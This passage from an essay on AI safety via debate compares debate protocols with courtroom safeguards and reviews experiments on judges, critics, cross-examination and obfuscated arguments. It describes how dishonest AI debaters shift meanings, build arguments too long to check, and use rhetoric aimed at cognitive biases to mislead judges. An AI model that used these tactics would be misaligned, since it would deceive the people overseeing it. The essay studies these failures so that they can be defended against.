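An appeal gives different judges a chance to find a mistake. In the safety case, the partial substitute is to hold several debates about the finished research paper and use it only if it passes every one. If a false paper has a 20 per cent chance of passing each debate, and the debates err independently, it will pass five in a row only about once in 3,000 attempts. But if the judge consistently misses the kind of error the paper contains, the paper may pass all five. In the Clark and de Berk cases, the corrections depended on people outside the courtroom who kept looking for evidence, and repeating a debate between the same models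 does not replace them.

Finally, courts hear from witnesses who are, at least in principle, independent of the advocates. A neighbour can say whether a car stopped without having a theory of the case, and the court can hear what she saw even if nobody can explain it. In a debate, the advocates usually supply the arguments and select the evidence. Two debaters cannot usefully argue about how a coin landed if nobody can reveal the result. Debate also suits claims that a debater can justify step by step. UK AISI notes that an AI system may know some truths only from having seen many examples, and be unable to argue for them convincingly.

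On all these points except disclosure, courts have protections that a basic debate lacks, yet they still convict innocent people. A debate without substitutes for those protections could therefore be less reliable than the courts' record suggests.

### Questioning a copy of the opponent

Developers can also invent safeguards that no court could use. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes how OpenAI researchers tested debate with human debaters in late 2019. They used short, tricky physics questions, and wanted judges to answer correctly more than 90 per cent of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. In the early free-form debates, even clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour were not reliable. The dishonest debater ignored awkward questions, pretended not to understand them, or changed the subject.

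The researchers responded by making the debaters focus on one disputed claim at a time. They then found that a dishonest debater could keep changing what its words meant. In one debate, an iceberg containing a large air bubble floats in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argues that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the volume of water it pushes aside) increases, so water spills over the edge.

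The dishonest debater uses "iceberg" to mean either the ice alone or the ice and air together. The displacement of the ice alone does increase, because more of it is now under water. But the air no longer pushes any water aside, so the total is unchanged and nothing spills. The dishonest debater says it meant only the ice when the honest one denies that the displacement increases, then goes back to talking about the ice and air together when the honest one denies that water will spill. This is difficult to explain to a judge within a few hundred characters, and the judge cannot simply punish ambiguity because honest debaters are sometimes ambiguous too.

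The researchers therefore added cross-examination, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues also use, in which a debater questions copies of its opponent. Here each copy is the opponent as it was when it made the claim. The honest debater asks whether the displacement includes the air. The copy has no information about which part of the argument the honest debater will attack, so it cannot choose the more convenient meaning. If the answer is the ice alone, the honest debater attacks the step from displacement to spilling. If the answer is the ice and air together, the debater attacks the claim that displacement increases. If different copies give different answers, the debater shows the judge the contradiction.

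In theory, this rule extends debate from PSPACE to a class called NEXP, which includes problems whose intermediate steps are too large to describe to the judge. Barnes and colleagues also found the rule promising in several practical examples. Because human debaters can't be copied, they proposed teams of two, in which one partner leaves the room and later answers from the notes made up to the relevant point. Courts similarly keep witnesses outside until they testify.

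Evidence about courtroom cross-examination is a weak guide to the debate rule of the same name. A lawyer questions a witness mainly to test memory and honesty, while the debate rule makes the opposing advocate commit to a meaning. But Fluet and Lanzi's warning that harsh questioning can trip up honest people may still apply. The rules let a debater ask the same question perhaps ten times and show the judge only one answer. If each of an honest debater's copies has a 5 per cent chance of a careless slip, the chance of at least one slip in ten answers is 40 per cent.

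Barnes and colleagues also suspected that training could become unstable, because a dishonest debater gains by giving answers that its opponent cannot predict, yet its own copies must agree with one another. The rule does not solve the problem of obfuscated arguments either, since a debater can commit to every word of an argument that is too long for either side to check.

### Proofs that no longer need a lay judge

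One of the hardest examples in Irving and colleagues' 2018 paper no longer needs a debate. In it, a lay judge decides whether a proof thousands of pages long is correct. One debater says the first mistake is in Lemma 23.8 on page 1729, the other defends that lemma, and they continue until they reach a step simple enough for the judge to check. The judge might not know what most of the words mean, which Irving and colleagues expected to make readers uneasy.

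A computer can now check every step of a mathematical proof. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proved the intended statement, and several checking programs had accepted the proof.

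People still had to check that the formal statement was the Riemann hypothesis, which experts had done when they vetted the version in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. This step can go wrong. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) warns that AI-generated code needs several tests before anyone relies on it. In a passage quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), the post reports that of 290 OpenAI results released with Lean code, about 38 have code that does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not said that it did. One of these papers claims to prove a conjecture open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a lesser result.

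The checks also leave people without an explanation. Torres reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026) that Alpöge released only the code because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. A lay judge following one path through a debate would not have understood the proof either, and would have been much less certain that it was correct.

Proof checkers can settle questions where every step follows strictly from the last, which are the ones on which debate looked strongest in theory. That leaves debate with questions such as whether a formal statement captures what people meant, whether a research plan is safe, and why a bridge fell. These depend on interpretation and on combining uncertain evidence, as most trials do, so the courts' record is a better guide to them than it was to the imaginary proof of 2018.

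## Do experiments with AI debate show the weaknesses seen in courts?

Most experiments with AI debate use questions with known answers and compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI argues unopposed for an answer that may be right or wrong. Consultancy is like a trial at which only one side has a lawyer. Doing better than consultancy is a fairly weak test of debate, because the judge might do better still with no help.

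### Stories that the judge could not read

The earliest results were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), people who knew a long text wrote one argument for the right answer to a question and one for a wrong answer. Judges who read both arguments were no more accurate than judges who read neither. The same team's *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) added a round of counter-arguments, but the arguments still made little difference to judges' accuracy.

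Those judges could skim the text for 90 seconds, so they may have paid little attention to the arguments. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) showed judges only the short passages of a science fiction story that the debaters chose to quote. The software marked genuine quotations, so debaters could hide evidence but not forge it, as Milgrom and Roberts assume. Most of the human debaters came from a university debating team. Judges were right in 84 per cent of debates and 74 per cent of consultancies.

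Judges got about two dozen of these debates wrong. In 46 per cent of those, the honest debater had not used important evidence from the story, and in 38 per cent the judge had missed a clear argument. Both failures also happen in court, where some defence lawyers never open the prosecution's files and Drew Whitley's judge did not check the record. When judges got a consultancy wrong, the most common reason (52 per cent) was that they could not get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. In debate, an opponent who has read the same story largely removes this problem, but in court Dennis's lawyer had not seen the prosecution's receipt.

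Several studies then replaced the people with AI models. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found that debates between strong models helped weaker judges who could not see the text, and helped more when the debaters were more persuasive. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) added tasks in mathematics, coding and logic. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant was randomly assigned a side. But when the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate did not consistently beat asking the judge to answer without a debate.

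In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a small model to win debates about stories hidden from the judge. This raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, although the training did not reward the model for being right. Training a consultant to persuade the same judge produced no such gain. The trained debater nearly doubled the number of words it quoted from the story, while the trained consultant quoted less and mostly repeated itself.

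Arnesen and colleagues also separated the value of hearing both sides from the value of letting them answer each other. Averaged over several stages of training, the judge was right 68 per cent of the time with one consultant and 77 per cent with a debate. With speeches from two consultants who never saw each other's arguments, it was right 75 per cent of the time. Most of debate's advantage over a single consultant therefore came from hearing both sides. The judge was also as accurate after one round of debate, in which neither side could reply, as after two.

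This is good evidence for giving each side an advocate. It is much weaker evidence that lying is harder than refuting a lie, because refutation apparently contributed so little. The debaters may just have been bad at refutation, since they were small models by the standards of 2024.

### When a critic helps the judge

Debate looks good in experiments with hidden stories partly because the judge needs someone to supply the evidence. A developer who supervises a capable AI system, by contrast, can often see the whole answer but has no idea whether it is correct. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this situation with 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles about grids. One AI proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct.

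The consultancy condition was also a fairer comparison. In many earlier studies, the consultant had to defend a wrong answer half the time. In this study, the proposer always defended its own solution, and the debate version differed only in adding a critic. The score, macro-F1, averages how well the judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones, so a judge that approves everything scores badly.

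| Task | Debaters | Judge | Change in the judge's score, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
| Logic puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Logic puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

The two small changes could easily be due to chance. The first gain in the table depended on the wording of the instructions, and shrank to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt.

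In the three successful pairings, the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. For instance, a critic might supply an input on which the program fails, and the judge could work through it. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge. Those judges also checked much less once a critic had spoken, and tended to summarise its disagreement as if it were a witness's testimony.

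Where debate worked, the judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected hardly any more of the right ones. The mock jurors in Levett and Kovera's experiment only became more sceptical in general. This may be because a judge can test an input that is said to make a solution fail, whereas a juror cannot rerun a scientific study. Elasky and colleagues do not know whether their result would carry over to subjects where answers are harder to check.

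Rebuttals again added nothing measurable. A single independent critique produced most of the benefit and cost less than a full debate. With only five pairings, the two conditions for success are a plausible hypothesis and may partly reflect the models' overall capability. Before relying on a debate, developers can still test whether the critic is better than the judge and whether the judge checks the critic's claims, which courts rarely do.

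### Judges who start with the wrong belief

Judges have no strong opinion about a science fiction story they have not read, so debates about such stories do little to test Fuller's worry that judges form a theory too early. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) come closer in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They recruited 507 people for five experiments on little-known scientific and technological developments. About half started with a false belief about the general topic. For example, somebody who believes that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed is also likely to give wrong answers about how governments regulated them.

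Each person chose between a true statement and a false one. In the main experiment, they then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, an improvement unlikely to occur by chance. In a separate group that questioned a single AI consultant, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent.

This is encouraging, but the debate group started with lower accuracy than the consultancy group. If reading a debate had merely confused people into guessing, their accuracy would still have risen from 41.3 per cent to about 50. The consultancy group was already at about 50 per cent, so guessing would not have raised its accuracy. With roughly a hundred people in each group, a final accuracy of 57.6 per cent is also not clearly better than chance. I would be surprised if debate did nothing here, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

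Pooling the answers helped more. When Carro and colleagues sorted the participants into small groups afterwards and weighted their votes by confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. In another experiment, groups talked for up to ten minutes after reading the debate, and the discussion did not improve accuracy. Juries talk for much longer, so this is weak evidence about jury deliberation. Confidence was a useful guide to accuracy, since people who were at least 85 per cent sure after the debate were right about three quarters of the time.

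AI judges gave mixed results. With no planted belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent after reading the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9, though that drop could be due to chance. The researchers also instructed models to hold a false belief. Under that instruction, Claude Sonnet 4 started at 13.1 per cent and fell to 8.1 after the debates, so hearing both sides did not correct it. However, instructing a model is a poor way to simulate a belief, because the model may have just been following the instruction.

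In panels made up of copies of one model, a copy that alone held the correct answer gave way to the majority somewhat more often than a copy that alone held a wrong answer. Mixing different models reversed this pattern, and discussion raised the accuracy of mixed panels of seven from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent. Developers who want a jury of AI judges should probably not use copies of a single model.

### Persuasion with an opponent in the room

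In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that dishonest human consultants fooled the judge 40 per cent of the time, while GPT-4 in the same role did so only 13 per cent of the time. That finding is now out of date. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. These results do not show whether an equally persuasive opponent would cancel the effect.

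*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, October 2026) reports a test of whether having an opponent is enough to counter manipulative rhetoric. In the study, 369 people each read one AI debate about a detective story. One debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, one debater used one of four rhetorical styles intended to exploit a known bias in human judgement. This was sometimes the debater accusing the culprit and sometimes the other.

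On average, the styles moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them (95 per cent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not that side was right. No style had a statistically significant effect on its own, but all four estimated effects favoured the side using the style, by 7.1 to 11.1 points.

Liu and colleagues kept an altered debate only if it moved at least one of six AI judges towards the altered side and moved none away. The 8.6 points are therefore an estimate of a style's effect after the failures have been filtered out, and an average speech in the same style would probably have less effect. The filtered estimate may be more relevant to AI debate, because training also discards whatever fails to persuade the judge.

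Only 30 per cent of readers noticed which side had used a style, and they chose that side 48 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for everyone else. People who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for those who gave other reasons. Telling judges to concentrate on physical evidence might help, though more careful readers may have done so anyway.

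Speaking order seemed to matter even more. Readers were right 63 per cent of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41 per cent when it spoke second. Thibaut and colleagues found the opposite in 1972, an advantage for the last speaker. But the experiment used only four stories, and in each story the same side always spoke first. The comparison is therefore between two pairs of stories, and one pair may have been harder.

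The researchers told the debaters which styles to use, so the study can't show whether AI systems would discover them in training. Two other results give some reason to expect that they would. The critic that Brown-Cohen and Kenton trained learned crude advocacy without being told to, and Carro and colleagues cite work by Wells and colleagues (2026) in which training by debate improved mathematical reasoning but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge.

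### Letting the two sides cooperate

If advocates exploit weak judges, one remedy is to have them cooperate instead of arguing opposing sides. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave two AI models the shared aim of finding the right answer. At each turn, both models identified the crux of their disagreement, meaning the premise or step on which it depended. Each then either kept its answer or adopted the other's. This is similar to the meeting that experts hold before they give concurrent evidence.

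They used 620 expert-level multiple-choice questions on which two models disagreed and one was right. The judges were much weaker models, which on their own answered only about 20 per cent correctly. The table shows their average accuracy with each kind of help.

| What the judge read | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing from the two models | 19.6% |
| A debate between fixed positions | 49.2% |
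| Separate arguments from each model | 57.0% |
| A cooperative discussion | 62.1% |

Debate did worse even than two sets of arguments written separately. The exchange between opponents apparently hindered these weak judges, whereas it had helped slightly in Arnesen and colleagues' experiment. When stronger models judged, cooperation lost its advantage and debate then did slightly better. So debate had the most trouble in the situation it is meant for, where the judge is much less capable than the debaters.

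Cooperation avoided the problem of the judge's weakness mainly by leaving few disagreements for the judge to settle. The two models reached agreement in at least 96 per cent of cases, and the judge almost always accepted their answer. In each pair, one model was right much more often than the other. A judge who always followed the more accurate model would have averaged 64.6 per cent accuracy, slightly more than the cooperative discussion achieved, though a weak judge might not know which model was more accurate.

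Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the method also assumes both models are honest, but argue that debate is about equally vulnerable to a dishonest model. That is doubtful, because debate gives the opponent a reason to expose a lie, while a cooperative partner may be talked into agreeing with it. Even honest models sometimes agreed on a wrong answer, and the judge then saw no disagreement that could signal the error. Inquisitorial procedure carries a similar risk. It works well when the investigator is competent and honest, but at Outreau the reviewing judges kept approving what the investigator had done.

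### Errors that neither side can find

Barnes and Christiano encountered obfuscated arguments when they had people debate physics. A dishonest debater could build an argument with so many parts that neither side could confidently say which part was wrong, although both knew the conclusion was wrong. Such arguments threaten debate even when the judge is careful and the honest debater is skilled.

For example, suppose the question is whether a certain 600-digit number is prime. A standard test can quickly show that it isn't, without revealing what divides it. The dishonest debater says it is prime, splits the possible factors into a million ranges, and claims for each range that it contains no factor. At least one of those claims must be false, but finding it would mean factoring the number, which may be beyond any computer. An honest debater who has to attack one claim can only guess, and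 will almost certainly pick a true one.

In this case the honest debater could explain the test to the judge instead, but in a physics dispute it may have only a well-founded sense that the conclusion is wrong. The PSPACE result avoids this difficulty by assuming debaters with unlimited computing power, who can always find the false step.

The judge has no good rule for long arguments in which nobody finds a flaw. If the judge accepts them, liars will produce long arguments, but if the judge rejects every long argument, honest debaters will lose whenever the truth is complicated. Michael and colleagues saw little of this problem in their debates, but their judges were answering questions about short stories from a few quotations.

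Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a reply in *Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate* (2025). One debater, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, states how likely each is to be true and doesn't have to find the false one. The prover then has to show that an estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues in the same way on a smaller claim.

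In the example of the 600-digit number, the estimator can say that each range is very likely, but not certain, to be free of factors. The prover cannot show that any particular estimate is wrong, because it does not know where the factor is either. The prover's ignorance of the error protected it in an ordinary debate but does not help it here.

The guarantee assumes stability, which means roughly that small changes in the estimates don't change the conclusion much. Suppose an honest prover has a sound argument with 100 steps, all of them necessary, and the estimator gives each step a 99 per cent chance of being right. If the steps are independent, the whole argument has only a 37 per cent chance. To win, the prover would have to show that each step's chance is 100 per cent rather than 99, which a few checks can't do.

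An argument with several independent supports is much more stable. If three independent measurements each have a 90 per cent chance of being right, and any one of them would prove that the hangers had corroded, the conclusion is 99.9 per cent certain. If each chance drops to 85 per cent, the conclusion is still 99.7 per cent certain. The method therefore works only if true claims have arguments like this, and nobody knows how many important claims do. It also requires debaters of comparable ability and a judge who is right about the smallest claims.

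A court would face the same problem if the town's engineer used a computer model with 4,000 assumptions to argue that the bridge's design was at fault. The firm's engineer is sure the model is wrong, because it predicts sagging that surveyors did not find, but neither engineer can identify the faulty assumption. To a juror, the model looks like a detailed case that the firm has failed to answer.

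Seema Misra's expert was in a similar position, but better disclosure of Fujitsu's records would have helped him. It would not help with a true obfuscated argument, because neither side can find the error even though both already have all the information.

Courts have a partial answer in the standard of proof. If the town relies on its model and the jury cannot tell whether to trust it, the town should lose. Michael and colleagues suggest that the judge in a debate could similarly report low confidence, or rule for a debater only when that debater has positively proved its case. This would prevent some confident mistakes. But debate could then no longer treat the absence of a refutation as evidence that a claim is true, which in theory gives it much of its power.

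### Simulated courtrooms

Steging, van Leeuwen and Zbiegień (2026), in *Investigating Multi-Agent Deliberation in Law*, modelled an AI debate on a court trial. One AI model played the plaintiff, the defendant and the judge on 1,250 yes-or-no questions from law exams, Japanese civil law, American tax law, privacy policies and a test of logic. The plaintiff argued for "yes", the defendant replied, the plaintiff responded to the defendant, and the judge decided.

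The simulated court did no better overall than the same model answering alone. The arguments changed the judge's answer to somewhat under a tenth of the questions, and the new answer was right in 47 per cent of those cases, so they made answers worse about as often as better. This is only limited evidence against AI debate, because the judge was the same model as the advocates and they had no information that it lacked.

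The simulated court did sometimes help when a text had more than one reasonable reading. One privacy policy said that an app might collect any information indicating a device's position, and the question was whether this covered location data from WiFi. The model alone answered no, because the policy didn't mention WiFi. The simulated court correctly decided that the general wording included it.

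*AgenticSimLaw* (Chun, Elkins and Lee, 2026) had AI models play a prosecutor, a defence lawyer and a judge to predict whether young American offenders would be arrested again within three years. The records came from a long-running survey, so the outcomes were already known. Each of 16 small models was tested in 100 simulated hearings. The best model in the hearings was right 76 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for the best model given a simple prompt instead of a hearing. Always predicting no arrest would have been right 72 per cent of the time.

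The hearings used 11 to 14 times as much text as asking a single model to reason step by step, but performance varied less between models on a measure that accounts for both missed arrests and false alarms. The lack of any gain in accuracy is not very surprising, since two people with the same record can later behave differently, and no argument can reveal which of them will be arrested.

Each hearing also produced a full transcript with the judge's reasons. Chun and colleagues warn against treating these records as evidence that the verdict was correct, because the models' stated confidence did not track their accuracy. Carro and colleagues' human judges were more often right when they were sure, so their uncertainty could warn of a mistake. A developer who relied on the AI judges in these hearings would not have had that warning.
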